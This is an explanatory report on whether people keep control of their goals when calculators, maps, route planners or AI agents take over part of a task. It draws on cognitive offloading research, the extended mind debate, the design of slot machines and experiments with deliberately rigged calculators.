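# Do people keep control of their goals when tools do part of the work?

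## What does it mean to keep control of a goal while a tool does part of the work?

People use tools to think as well as to act. A calculator does sums, a navigation device finds the way, and a shopping list holds what its writer would otherwise have to remember. AI agents do more. They receive a request, plan the steps and carry them out with other software. According to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), they can already book travel and pay online, among other things. Someone who uses any of these tools normally has a goal, which is what they want from the activity as a whole. They may or may not keep control of that goal when a tool does part of the work.

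### Cognitive offloading

Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing over mental work. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, defined it as physical action that reduces the mental processing a task requires. They gave two examples, tilting the head to make sense of a rotated picture, which needs no device, and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026), in *Get the unbalance right*, distinguish bodily actions, such as counting on the fingers, from actions that change an object, such as writing a note.

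Reminders can make people much more likely to do what they intended. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which people dragged numbered circles to the bottom of a box while remembering that certain circles belonged at another edge. They typically got 50 to 60 per cent of those circles right from memory and 90 to 100 per cent with reminders. Gilbert and colleagues treat an intention as a mental representation of a future goal or action, so a reminder can preserve a goal that would otherwise be forgotten. Some philosophers go further and count certain aids as parts of the mind. Their usual example is the notebook of Otto, an imaginary man with a failing memory.

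Risko and Gilbert's definition assumes that a person already has a task. It covers both counting on one's fingers and typing a request for an AI agent to arrange a weekend, but we can't use it to tell whether the person decided what the weekend was for. That depends on which part of the activity moved to the tool.

### From the goal to the single turn

Suppose a woman's goal is to be with her uncle on his birthday. She would like to arrive by noon, spend little and avoid motorways. These are her criteria, the standards she uses to compare ways of getting there. Her plan is an ordered set of steps: buy a present on Friday, take the car, leave at eight. The plan contains smaller goals, such as having the present by Friday night. It also includes a route, which consists of single turns. Each turn is a subtask, a bounded piece of work that serves a higher-level goal.

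Traffic psychology has a similar ladder. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, take it from John Michon, who in 1985 divided driving into planning the trip, manoeuvring in traffic and operating the car, with each higher level constraining the ones below. (Engineers also divide automation into four stages, from gathering information to acting on a decision.) Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, extend the ladder to people and organisations of every kind and put ideals at the top, above any particular goal. The visit, for example, serves a further purpose, perhaps staying close to the family. The goal therefore depends on which activity we are looking at, and for this trip it is the visit.

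Four tools take over different amounts of the woman's work:

| Layer | In the example | Clock | Paper map | Route planner | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Be with her uncle on his birthday | She decides | She decides | She decides | She decides, if her request is clear |
| Criteria | Noon, cheap, no motorways | She decides | She decides | She chooses among the settings; the software supplies the rest | The agent fills in what she left out |
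| Plan | Present on Friday, car, leave at eight | She decides | She decides | She decides | The agent drafts it |
| Route | Which roads to take | She decides | She reads it off the map | The software computes it | The agent picks it or buys a train ticket |
| Single turns | Left at the church | She decides | She decides | The software announces them; she steers | Depends on the vehicle |

The clock does only one subtask, timekeeping, and leaves every row of the table to her. The map stores the layout of the roads, but she still compares one road with another. A route planner makes the comparison for her and sets some of the criteria. She can tell it to avoid motorways, but if it has no setting for "spend little", it chooses a route by its own weighting of time against distance.

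She may type only "get me to my uncle's birthday, and keep it cheap" to the agent. Unless the agent asks her, its software then decides how much later she should arrive to save ten pounds. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as transferring the authority to carry out a task, and links vague requests with greater discretion for the agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a range from simple outsourcing to a software routine up to agents that pursue any number of sub-goals without asking permission. A longer, more careful request narrows the agent's discretion but cannot remove it. According to *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, a client who wants to benefit from the delegate's local knowledge cannot specify everything, and a helpful delegate must often go beyond the literal request. If the railway line is closed that morning, the woman presumably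 wants the agent to find a bus.

The agent in the table's last column has a good deal of freedom, but developers could give it less. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability. They describe five roles for the user, and the same software could support all five. As an operator, the woman would plan the trip herself and ask the agent for help with parts of it. A collaborator can edit the agent's draft directly, while a consultant can comment on it and ask for changes. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, such as paying. An observer can watch the agent and switch it off.

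### Setting, checking and revising

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think that setting the general plan, the top layer of Michon's ladder, is not enough to keep control. By that standard, a passenger in a self-driving car might count as in control merely because the car responds to her plan, though she neither understands nor influences the processes that turn it into movement. They describe this as "very loose reins". Their own requirement, which they call tracking, is that the system's behaviour should vary with the relevant human reasons for acting.

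Chin and colleagues emphasise instead that losing control of a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. A delivery company does not steer its lorries. It sets routes, constraints and bonuses for drivers who have goals of their own, and it can still get parcels delivered as it intends. The two positions are compatible. The company can leave the steering to its drivers because it finds out whether the parcels arrive and can change the routes when they do not. A passenger who cannot check or correct the journey in this way still has her original wish, but no control over whether it is fulfilled.

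Keeping control of a goal means being able to set it, check whether the work still serves it, and revise it or stop. This is a working definition for this report, and its exact wording does not come from an established theory. The closest published account is by Chin and colleagues, who define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that goals need to be reset as circumstances change, and that pursuing them takes a repeated loop of sensing, deciding and acting.

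The birthday trip shows how a person can lose one part and keep the others.

*Setting.* An agent with access to the woman's calendar finds the birthday and proposes a complete visit before she has thought about it. She can read the whole proposal, change it or decline it, but the goal did not start with her, and she might have chosen a long phone call on her own. She loses only some control over setting the goal, because anyone who can replace a goal can in a sense set one. She loses more if the service accepts only its own packaged outings, because she can then inspect and cancel but cannot enter the visit she had in mind.

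*Checking.* She sets the goal and can cancel at any time, but the agent tells her only that it has arranged the trip. The train arrives at two, when lunch is over. She could still step in, but nothing in the agent's report gives her a reason to.

*Revising.* She chose the visit and follows each booking on her screen. That morning her uncle calls to say he is ill and would rather see her next week. If she has only the observer's role that Feng and colleagues describe, she can read the activity log and press an emergency switch, but she cannot give new instructions. She can stop the trip but not postpone it, which is a reason to ask about stopping and changing separately.

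All three are abilities, and a person can have an ability without using it. A driver who has not glanced at the map for an hour may still be able to check where she is, or she may have lost the knowledge to do so. How often people check a tool's work is therefore some evidence of control, but people who rarely check could be doing so because they rightly trust the tool, because they don't care or because they can't judge its work.

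### Skill, results and the feeling of control

Few researchers have measured control of goals in this sense. One difficulty is that "control" has several meanings. In *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, Skinner (1996) analysed more than 100 related terms and distinguished objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. In *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?*, Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) found a similar range of meanings in research on human-computer interaction. Some work on "agency" concerned carrying out a task and some concerned deciding about it. Some dealt with the user's experience and some with material involvement, so a headline about lost agency can refer to any of these.

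Skill is the ability to do a step without the tool. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (2021) reports that offloading improved people's immediate performance but diminished their later memory, so good work with a tool is a poor guide to what its user can do unaided. A woman who cannot find her uncle's village without a navigation device has lost a skill, but she still decides whether to go. The loss affects her control when she needs that skill to check the device. If she doesn't know the local geography, she may not notice that the device is taking her to a village of the same name in the next county.

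Control is also separate from results. She could arrive on time on a trip that somebody else chose for her, and snow could stop a trip that she had full say over. The working definition therefore differs from that of Chin and colleagues, who treat reliable achievement as half of control. Leaving achievement out has a drawback, since a person who sets goals and never reaches any has rather little control. But if success counted as control by definition, every study in which a tool improved performance would also show that its users stayed in control, leaving nothing to investigate.

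The feeling of control is the easiest of these to measure, but it can be badly misleading. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had 17 students use two keys to steer a moving dot into a square on a screen. The dot responded after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the trials, once the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the square, the program secretly helped by ignoring any key press that would have turned it away. It ignored 31.5 per cent of commands on average at the shortest delay and 50.4 per cent at the longest. After each trial the students rated how much control they had had over the dot. At the two longer delays they gave higher ratings when the program was helping, and only one of the 17 noticed what it was doing. Wen and colleagues concluded that when people cannot easily match their actions to the effects, they infer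 control from success. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a review, describes earlier work in which ratings of control followed performance even when participants knew that outside factors were largely responsible for it.

The students lost control of some individual turns, but the dot still went where they wanted, and faster, so it would be hasty to call them simply mistaken. The experiment didn't test what happened when students changed their minds. If a student had decided halfway to send the dot to another corner, the key for turning away would have done nothing, so the help was harmless only while the student's goal matched the program's target.

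Studies of AI often measure only the feeling of control. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a November 2026 experiment, 300 people read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. Their average rating for sense of control on a seven-point scale was 5.07 for low involvement, 3.94 for moderate and 3.32 for high. Nobody actually gained or lost control, and the scenarios described how much authority the human had, so the ratings largely show that readers took in the description.

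*To cheat or not to cheat?* (Dai, Nie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,045 Chinese undergraduates about how far they felt able to set goals for an AI tool, steer it and correct it, and whether they habitually verified its output. The first measure is close to the definition of control used here, but it records how much control students felt they had. Students who felt more in control also reported somewhat more dishonest use of AI, whereas those who habitually verified its output were markedly less dependent on it. A single survey cannot establish causes, and the students were describing their own habits, but the difference is a good reason to treat feeling in control and verifying output as separate measures.

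### Two simple answers

One familiar answer is that tools only serve the aims people give them. Clocks and maps fit this answer well, as does Chin and colleagues' example of a thermostat, which keeps a room within a temperature range that a person chose. On this view, an AI agent just takes on more subtasks. If so, people's goals and criteria should not change with the tool they use, and they should be able to notice a plan going wrong and change it as easily as before.

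The opposite answer is that handing over any part of the work weakens people's control of their goals. Doing the work themselves gives people chances to find out what they want. If the woman compares the roads herself, she may discover that she would rather take the coast road and arrive at one o'clock. Each step she hands over removes one of these chances. If this holds generally, calculators and paper maps should also do some damage, and the damage should grow with the amount of work handed over.

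Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents. Travel was among the areas where people were most willing to delegate, and in their written answers they often wanted the agent to do much of the work while a human kept oversight or the final decision. These are preferences about imagined cases, so they don't show whether people can keep that control in practice. *Outsourcing cognition* (2025) distinguishes three grades of offloading: assistive, in which the user still directs the tool; substitutive, in which ready answers replace the user's own effort; and disruptive, which wears down self-regulation. The scheme grades tools by their effects on memory, attention and learning. For control of goals, which decisions a tool takes over may matter more than how much effort it saves. An agent booking a trip can decide in a second that a low fare matters more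 than arriving in time for lunch, whereas a calculator can save its user an hour of arithmetic without changing what the result is for.

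## Does the extended mind thesis show that the user stays in charge?

The extended mind thesis is the claim that objects outside the body can be parts of a person's mind when they play the right role. Even if it is true, it doesn't show that the user stays in charge. If a woman's phone is part of her mind, it doesn't follow that she has handed nothing over to it, or that she works out whatever the phone works out. The debate about the thesis is still useful because it shows what a tool must be like for its user to stay in charge.

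### The argument

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with a person judging whether shapes on a computer screen would fit into sockets. In the first case, she rotates the shapes in her imagination. In the second, she can press a button that rotates the image on the screen. In the third, set in the future, she has a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. The implant's work looks like thinking. The button does the same computation, and the obvious difference is that it is outside her skull. Clark and Chalmers argue that this difference can't settle whether the button's work is part of her thinking, because whether location matters is the question in dispute.

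In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into a wall and can press a button to turn them. Clark and Chalmers cite an estimate by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio that choosing the button and turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often turned a shape to find out whether it would fit. Clark and Chalmers draw the parity principle from such cases: a part of the world is part of the thinking if it works as a process that we would readily call thinking had it gone on in the head.

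The philosopher Brie Gertler distinguishes this step, which could cover a calculator that someone always carries and uses, from a second, more contentious one about beliefs. In Clark and Chalmers's example, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, decides to go, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, also decides to go, and looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere. We would normally say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, available to guide her. Otto's notebook plays the same role, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that he too had the belief before he looked. They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks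 to 51st Street, so they conclude that the two men have different beliefs although nothing inside their heads differs.

Few address books would qualify. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's notebook:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

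Clark and Chalmers treat the first three conditions as crucial. They call the fourth, that the person consciously accepted the information in the past, arguable, since people may acquire ordinary beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. Short interruptions in access don't matter. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, just as Inga can't consult her memory when she is asleep.

### Whose goal takes Otto to the museum?

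Clark and Chalmers explain Otto's walk by his desire to go to the museum and his belief that it was on 53rd Street. The notebook supplies only the belief, while the goal and the decision to act on it come from Otto. In the standard example of an extended mind, therefore, nobody had reason to doubt that the user controlled his goal.

The thesis also addresses a different question, about where thinking takes place rather than who governs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Externalism About the Mind* classes it as a view about the vehicles, or bearers, of mental content. A smoker may have very little control over his craving, even though it is inside his head. The delivery company that Chin and colleagues describe controls where its parcels go, although nobody would count its lorries as part of a mind.

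If Otto's notebook also held goals, such as the entry "Tuesday: see the exhibition", the reasoning about the address implies that the entry could be a standing intention of his. Clark and Chalmers come close to this case when they suggest that the waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a customer's beliefs about her favourite meals, which might even count as extended desire. If Otto wrote the entry, he set the goal and the notebook preserves it. But suppose his nephew wrote it in a good imitation of Otto's hand, and Otto reads it, endorses it automatically and goes. The entry then has the first three features, and only the fourth, past endorsement, gives a reason to deny that the goal was his. Whether a goal is the user's own can therefore depend mainly on the condition that Clark and Chalmers find arguable. They ask whether Otto would believe information that someone had planted in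 his notebook, but they give no firm answer.

Automatic endorsement, the third condition, also conflicts with checking. If Otto stops to ask whether an entry is right, he is treating the notebook as an outside source rather than as his own memory, so a user never questions a tool that fits the condition perfectly. A defender of the thesis can reply that Inga doesn't question her memory either, and nobody thinks she has lost control. This is a good reply for a notebook that only Otto writes in, but it is much weaker for a tool that other people can alter. Psychologists have since tested whether people notice when someone tampers with their stored lists.

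### Connected to the mind or part of it?

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, two of the thesis's main critics, object that being connected to a process is different from being part of it. Otto might not find the museum without a lamp to read his notebook by at night, but the lamp isn't part of his beliefs. According to a review of *Extended Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they also hold that cognition requires manipulating representations with non-derived content. The ink marks in the notebook stand for an address only because people use them that way, whereas states of Inga's brain supposedly have their meaning without any such convention.

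The Twin Otto case offers an answer to the first point. Changing the entry would send Otto to a different street, but changing the lamp would not, so the entry guides him in a way the lamp does not. Clark challenges the test of non-derived content by imagining a Martian whose biological memory stores pictures of printed pages. The printed words have derived meaning, yet we would surely count the Martian's recall as thinking. O'Regan argues in a doctoral thesis that the test cannot settle whether an object is part of thinking or merely enables it, and that the debate has stalled for lack of a decisive argument.

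The stalemate has little bearing on control of goals. Otto chose to go to the museum whether his notebook is part of his mind, as Clark and Chalmers argue, or a tool outside it, as Adams and Aizawa argue. A wrong entry would send him to the wrong street either way. The dispute does affect how seriously we should take interference by others. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be morally equivalent to interfering with the person. Tearing pages out of Otto's notebook would then be more like injuring him than like petty theft, but this stronger moral protection would not help him notice tampering.

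### Supports that serve somebody else

The philosopher Kim Sterelny agrees that people depend heavily on outside supports, but he pays more attention to other people's interests. Timms and Spurrett's *Hostile Scaffolding* takes from his 2003 book the idea of an informationally hostile environment, in which other creatures with competing interests shape the signals. Female *Photuris* fireflies, for example, imitate the mating signals of other species and eat the males that respond. The male dies because he responds automatically. An animal can protect itself by relying less on single cues, though the extra mental capacity this requires has drawbacks. Otto likewise needs to be vigilant if other people can reach his notebook, and he can't be vigilant if he endorses what it says automatically.

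Sterelny did not expect manipulation of shared tools to be common. He thought the danger lay mostly in high-stakes, one-to-one dealings, such as someone altering Otto's notebook to exploit him. Underground railway maps are safer because there are many copies, and many people use them at unpredictable times. A saboteur who altered one could not predict whom it would mislead or how he would benefit.

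Timms and Spurrett think this underestimates the problem. They define scaffolding as external structure that changes the cognitive demands of a task. They call it hostile when it does so in ways that undermine the interests of the person doing the task and serve someone else's. A badly designed calendar that wastes its owner's time isn't hostile, because nobody benefits from the waste.

Their main example is the slot machine, where the task is deciding whether to go on playing. With a fair mechanical machine, a player could form a reasonable idea of the odds by watching the reels. This no longer works with electronic machines, because a random number generator determines the result and the machine then stops the reels to match. Virtual reel mapping, which Inge Telnaes patented in 1984, has the generator draw from many more numbers than the reel has visible stops, and most of the extra numbers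 correspond to blanks or low-paying positions. Suppose that each of three reels shows ten stops, one of them a bell. Three bells seem to have a chance of 1 in 1,000. If the generator draws from 50 numbers per reel and only one stands for the bell, the true chance is 1 in 125,000. Longer odds allow the casino to advertise a larger jackpot. The patent states that players should perceive better chances than the machine offers.

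Casinos also track individual players. In 2005 Harrah's planned a system that would estimate each player's "pain point", the loss at which she would probably stop, and send an employee with vouchers shortly before she reached it. Players disliked the interruption, so casinos turned to less obtrusive methods, such as sending credits straight to the machine.

A player who came for an evening's fun may still want that, and she can physically get up and leave. But the machine distorts the information she needs to judge whether the evening is still worth the money, so she may not stop when she otherwise would. The patents are good evidence of the designers' intentions but weaker evidence of how much players' decisions change. Timms and Spurrett acknowledge that researchers dispute one proposed mechanism, the motivating effect of near misses.

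Their answer to Sterelny is that a casino, unlike a saboteur of railway maps, controls the whole building, can watch each player and profits from anyone who stays. An app can do much the same without a building because its users carry the device with them. The answer is convincing wherever a supplier can observe individual users and earns more when they keep using the product. The topic has since grown into a journal collection on situated cognitive harm, presented in *Introduction: Scaffolding Bad* (Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton, 2025).

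### The extended will

Outside supports can also strengthen people's control over their goals. Heath and Anderson (2010) argue this in *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, using the example of a man who leaves the dishes in the sink although he knows that the dirt will harden and that he will regret the delay. By his own account he has the right goal, but he fails to act on it. Heath and Anderson suspect that people who seem to have great willpower have often arranged their lives so that they seldom need it. They call this distributed willpower.

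Someone who wants to run every morning can put her running shoes in front of the coffee maker to remind her before she sits down with the newspaper. She can also lay out her clothes the evening before to make starting easier. If the internet keeps her from her work, she can install software that blocks it for set hours. Other people can help by setting deadlines, and she can give her partner permission to nag her.

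As evidence, Heath and Anderson point to college students, who have much more trouble with procrastination in their first two years than the general public does. Students' procrastination predicts little about how they work in other settings, which is odd if it reflects a fixed weakness of character. Heath and Anderson attribute it to the loss of parental supervision and home routines. This explanation fits, but students also differ from other adults in age and the kind of work they do, and the chapter doesn't separate these influences.

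Having the shoes in place gives the runner more control over her goal, but it doesn't help her decide whether running is worth her time. On a web page titled *Extended will, procrastination, and executive autonomy* (2013), Joel Anderson distinguishes "executive" autonomy, the ability to carry out intentions one has chosen, from "legislative" autonomy. The extended will concerns executive autonomy.

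Supports of this sort can make it harder to revise a goal. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore whatever he ordered later, so he kept his earlier aim by giving up the power to change it. Heath and Anderson also mention a study of women who decided before labour to do without pain relief. A majority changed their minds once active labour had begun, and almost all of those returned to their original view within three months. A device that enforced the first decision would have served the aim they held before and afterwards, but it would also have overruled them when they knew most about the pain. Heath and Anderson admit that one might easily side with the woman in labour.

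People also don't choose all of their supports. Bars used to close early and buses stopped running, which helped people get to bed on time whether or not they had asked for help. Heath and Anderson see that this point could be used to excuse paternalism, and they leave open how to balance the help against that danger. A last bus and a slot machine both influence what a person does by changing her surroundings, and she may have designed neither. But the bus may help her do what she meant to do, while the slot machine may keep her from doing it.

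### AI as part of the user

Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, apply the extended mind thesis to AI. They define a cognitive extender as an external element, physical or virtual, that is coupled to a person in a way that enables or improves her thinking, and whose benefit disappears when it is removed. They use translation as an example. Having a program translate a whole novel on its own is outsourcing. A reader who studies the result and picks up its turns of phrase has internalised them. A translator who leaves the easy passages to the program, translates the hard ones herself and corrects what makes no sense is using an extender. Hernández-Orallo and Vold consider the tool's lack of autonomy crucial, because otherwise the person and the tool would be collaborating.

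In their account, a tool counts as an extender partly because the user controls it, so we can't cite its status as an extender to prove that the user is in control. Having an agent book a trip from a one-line request is outsourcing, so the thesis gives us no reason to think the user stays in charge there.

Planning is a harder case. Hernández-Orallo and Vold list it among the abilities AI could extend, and they expect assistants to plan people's days, whereas older calendars only stored appointments. Such an assistant does much more than Otto's notebook, even if its user approves every entry. They also foresee extenders that model their users and become tools for surveillance and manipulation, a worry similar to Timms and Spurrett's.

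Clark takes a more relaxed view in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He writes that it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly incorporate non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we think about AI's threats and promises. This fairly answers anyone who thinks that handing over mental work is damaging in itself, but it doesn't tell us whether a particular hybrid system serves the person in it. Casinos exploit the same readiness to rely on outside structure. *The extended hollowed mind* (2025) accepts the analogy between AI and older tools, such as calculators and search engines, when people hand over procedures or retrieval, but calls it misleading when they hand over integrative reasoning, such as synthesis and evaluation.

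Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position: AI as Part of Self*, want designers to treat AI as a component of the user's own cognition, with humans staying responsible for goals and values. They also describe users who incorporate AI-generated preferences into how they see themselves. If that happens, a goal that a user sets may have started as the system's suggestion, and making her responsible for goals would not be enough to keep her in charge. The paper also warns against delegation without clear boundaries and asks for safeguards such as justifications, signals of uncertainty and diverse sources. These safeguards would help only people who don't simply accept the AI's answers.

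### When the tool supplies part of the intention

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that some uses of AI no longer fit the model of Otto. They imagine someone at a conference who is describing the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing and can't find the right word. A colleague offers "abstruse". It is the word she wanted, and she adopts it as her own. An AI system could offer such words while a person is still speaking or writing.

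They call the result "midtention", a state between intention, which comes from within, and extension into outside objects. It occurs when a generative system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally makes something, while she keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the product. The contributions have to be fine-grained, so completing a programmer's code as she types comes closer to midtention than a chatbot producing a whole text on request, which counts as conversation.

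Otto's notebook never originates anything. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo contrast it with a smart tennis racket that adjusts the player's movements during a stroke. The racket may feel like part of her arm, but it anticipates what she will do and intervenes on a scale she is not fully aware of. Smooth use of a notebook is a sign that it responds to its owner, whereas smooth use of the racket can hide the fact that the player isn't the only source of direction. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo say that the structure of an AI's output derives from human purposes, which may include those of the company that trained it. They don't attribute purposes of its own to the AI.

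Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo illustrate the danger with a diner who is having fish on a hot day. She starts to ask for a fresh white wine, but before she names one, her smart glasses whisper a brand whose maker has paid for the promotion. She might have chosen it anyway, but she might equally have chosen either of two others on the list. She can keep her sense of authorship, but in their view this doesn't guarantee that the choice is fully authentic.

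Midtention goes further than the extended mind thesis but is compatible with its account of where thinking takes place. Clark and Chalmers did not limit the thesis to passive storage. The button in their second case performs a computation, and they count people brainstorming around a table as a coupled system. But Otto's case does not work as a model of control in midtention. His notebook was safe for him because it returned what he had already accepted, whereas the diner accepts the brand only as she hears it and has no earlier decision to compare it with.

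How much this matters depends on what the system completes. The diner still has her goal (a pleasant meal) and her criteria (fresh and white), and she can refuse the suggestion. If her unfinished sentence had been "This weekend I would really like to...", the system could have supplied the goal. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo name several reasons why people might adopt a suggestion, including trust, laziness and its closeness to what they were about to say, but their cases are imagined and don't show how common each reason is. A user who accepts the suggestion loses nothing if she would have finished the sentence the same way, but otherwise her weekend plan came from the software, and it may feel just as much like her own.

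## What happened when calculators took over arithmetic?

A pocket calculator takes over much less of a task than the smart glasses that finished the diner's order. If a woman uses one to calculate a 15 per cent tip on a $21 dinner bill, she has already decided to tip, chosen the percentage and worked out that she needs to multiply 21 by 0.15. The calculator only does the multiplication.

Using the calculator doesn't change her goal, because her keystrokes specify the operation completely and multiplying 21 by 0.15 has one right answer. Unlike a route planner or an AI agent, the calculator needs no criteria for choosing between answers. She can also check the result in her head in a few seconds. Ten per cent of 21 is about 2, half of that is 1, and the total of 3 is close to the $3.15 on the display.

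Users sometimes specify less than they think. Many simple calculators work from left to right, so typing 2 + 3 × 4 gives 20, while scientific calculators multiply first and give 14. Someone who doesn't know which rule her calculator follows may get the wrong total, but her goal doesn't change.

### What an estimate catches

A college bursar who uses a calculator to work out the cost of 465 chairs at £87 each can check the answer with a method called rounding and range. Craghead (1991) explains the method with the same two numbers in *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation*. Rounding both numbers down gives 400 × 80 = 32,000, and rounding both up gives 500 × 90 = 45,000. The exact answer, 40,455, must lie between them, so the bursar can reject any figure outside that range.

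| What went wrong | Figure on the display | Does the range catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| He left out a digit (46 × 87) | 4,002 | Yes |
| He pressed plus instead of times | 552 | Yes |
| A fault added 120 per cent | 89,001 | Yes |
| A fault added 15 per cent | 46,523.25 | Yes, narrowly |
| A fault added 10 per cent | 44,500.50 | No |
| He swapped two digits (465 × 78) | 36,270 | No |
| He forgot the 20 per cent sales tax | 40,455 | No |

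With a little more effort, he could catch some of the errors that fall within the range. Since 5 × 7 is 35, the answer must end in 5, which rules out 36,270. He could also catch the 10 per cent fault by using a tighter range, from 460 × 85 (39,100) to 470 × 90 (42,300).

However, the bursar can't discover the missing tax by estimating 465 × 87, because the calculator did that multiplication correctly and he needed a different one. Nor can he learn from an estimate that the college has room for only 365 chairs, or that repairing the old ones would make more sense. Estimation checks only the subtask, so he has to know what the chairs are for to check whether the purchase still serves its purpose.

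### Did pupils lose the skill they need for checking?

Estimating takes some mathematical ability. *Taking the Guesswork out of Computational Estimation* (Cochran and Dugger, 2013) connects estimation with number sense and an understanding of the operations. If calculators weakened these skills, people would gradually lose the ability to check the calculators' answers.

Education researchers studied this worry for decades, mostly by comparing classes that used calculators with classes that didn't. In an early tally, mainly of primary schools, Marilyn Suydam counted 43 comparisons in which the calculator group scored higher and five in which the other group did. Such a tally counts a tiny difference the same as a huge one. A meta-analysis avoids this by putting every result on a common scale. This is usually the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation,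 which measures how widely scores vary.

Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, demonstrated his method on research about hand-held calculators. In 1986 he and Donald Dessart published an analysis of 79 studies of school mathematics. In every grade except the fourth, pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching had better basic pencil-and-paper skills, both in exercises and in problem solving. In fourth grade (ages nine to ten), sustained calculator use seemed to hold back basic skills. Calculator users also liked mathematics more and felt more confident about it.

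Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that did not. When pupils had calculators in both lessons and tests, they got better at carrying out operations and solving problems. When the tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but there was no sign that calculator use had hindered pupils' development. The tests without calculators are more informative here because they show whether pupils kept the arithmetic they would need to catch a calculator's errors.

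Jamaal Young has since combined three decades of meta-analyses on technology in mathematics teaching. He found benefits from every type, with the largest from technology that did computation for students, though his synthesis covers much more than calculators. But *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) cites several studies in which heavier calculator use went together with weaker mathematical skill. Those are associations, and people who find arithmetic hard may use calculators more. Most of the studies in Ellington's analysis, meanwhile, date from the 1980s and 1990s, before pupils carried a calculator on their phones all day. The older evidence is reassuring about calculators in teacher-planned lessons, but it can't show what a lifetime of constant access does.

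### Rigged calculators

Many people don't check a calculator's answers even when they could. Craghead describes a 1980 experiment in which Robert Reys and three colleagues wired a calculator to give wrong answers, then asked students and adults who were good at estimating to check their estimates with it. They usually accepted the wrong answer and assumed that their own estimate was at fault, though the estimate should have alerted them to the calculator's error.

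LaCour and colleagues ran three larger experiments with an on-screen calculator, telling American undergraduates that they were helping to test a tutoring program. In the first, the calculator added 15 per cent to two of the answers for 120 of the students. The second raised this to 120 per cent, after pilot tests showed that errors of 30, 60 and 90 per cent did little to increase suspicion. It also added a problem whose answer had the wrong sign and one whose answer was impossibly large. The third repeated this design but offered students the chance of a prize. The researchers counted a student as suspicious if she retyped the whole calculation, or if she saw the wrong answer but entered the right one.

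| Problem | Right answer | Answer shown | Suspicious users, no prize | Suspicious users, prize offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) | not tested |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) | not tested |
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
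| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

Students could have caught even the smaller errors with a quick check. Since 7,200 ÷ 12 is 600, the answer to 6,766 ÷ 12 can't be 648, yet 101 of the 109 students who used the calculator for that problem showed no suspicion. The difference between 1994 and 1942 has to end in 2, so 60 can't be right either.

In all three experiments, students who scored higher on tests of numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, were more likely to become suspicious. They used the calculator about as often as the other students, so their advantage came from noticing strange results rather than from avoiding the calculator.

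The wording of the problem mattered when the errors were large. Half of the students in each experiment saw the subtraction as a question about the age of a grandmother born in 1942, while the others saw only the numbers. Students who read about the grandmother and similar situations were more likely to notice the 120 per cent errors, probably because 114 is far more surprising as a person's age than as a number. With the 15 per cent errors, which made the grandmother a plausible 60, the wording made no detectable difference.

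Two other measures did not help. A four-second delay before each answer, meant to give students time to estimate it themselves, had no detectable effect. Students scored better on the numeracy tests when those in the top 15 per cent had a chance of winning a $5 gift card, but they were no more suspicious of the calculator overall. The prize was small, so the experiment is weak evidence about people with a lot to lose.

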